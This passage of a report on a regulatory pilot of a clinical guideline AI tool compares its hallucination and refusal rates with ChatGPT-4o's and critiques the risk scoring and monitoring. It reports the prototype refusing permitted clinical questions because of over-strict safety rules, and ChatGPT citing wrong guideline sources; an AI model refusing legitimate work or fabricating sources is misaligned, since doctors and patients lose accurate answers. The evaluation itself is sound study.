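| Early prototype | No answer | 35 of 413 (8.5%) | 0 of 80 |
| Later version | Hallucinations | 0 of 436 | 23 of 436 (5.3%) |
| Later version | No answer | 5 of 436 (1.1%) | 3 of 436 (0.7%) |

Finding no hallucinations in 436 independent answers would put the true rate below about 0.7%, with 95% confidence. This is a strong result, but the questions came from the tool's own library, and ChatGPT-4o is now an old model. Eight of ChatGPT's 23 hallucinations involved an incorrect guideline source, which would have misled a doctor who trusted it.

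The prototype's strict safety rules made it refuse too often. Even the later version did not answer a question about "referral criteria" for leg ulcers, though it answered one about signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needs a referral. MHRA scored each system's risk by multiplying likelihood by severity, which gave SmartGuideline a 2 and ChatGPT a 9. The low score depends on the assumption that a missing answer carries no clinical risk because the doctor has no information to act on. That seems optimistic, since a doctor who gets no answer about referral may decide not to refer.

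The test also counted an omission only when the tool gave no answer. An answer that named the right drug but left out a condition for using it would not have counted as an omission. NHS clinicians judged some of the NICE system's answers unsafe because of omissions of this kind.

AutoMedica also ran 1,000 questions ten times each. The answers were 94% to 97% similar in meaning on automatic measures and varied mostly in wording, according to the report. The results of Yun and colleagues showed that such scores can miss a changed conclusion, so counting changed recommendations would be a better test.

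Nineteen trainee GPs then tried the tool. Among those who rated its answers, 83% found them at least moderately explainable, and all thought that scientific and clinical consensus supported them. These opinions do not show how well the trainees would have spotted a wrong answer. The pilot had no threshold for how much explanation is enough, and MHRA expects the amount needed to vary with a clinician's knowledge and familiarity with the patient.

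UK rules require that a medical device's benefits outweigh its known and foreseeable risks, and that developers reduce those risks mainly through product design. A citation list alone would not meet these requirements. The MHRA has since run a second phase with seven more technologies, including one for clinical note-taking (*Advancing AI regulation in healthcare*, 2026).

Doctors may not reliably catch the AI's errors. In its account of another project in the pilot, a monitoring system for AI that reads chest X-rays, MHRA warns that automation bias "makes human-in-the-loop an ineffective mitigation strategy". The system tracks how often staff agree with the AI, because very high agreement may mean that they have stopped checking.

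A hospital could track the same figure for guideline answers, but it would be hard to interpret on its own. If the AI is right 98% of the time, doctors should agree with it 98% of the time. The hospital would also have to find out how often doctors agree when the AI is wrong, for example by giving them invented cases in which some answers state the wrong dose but cite a real guideline.
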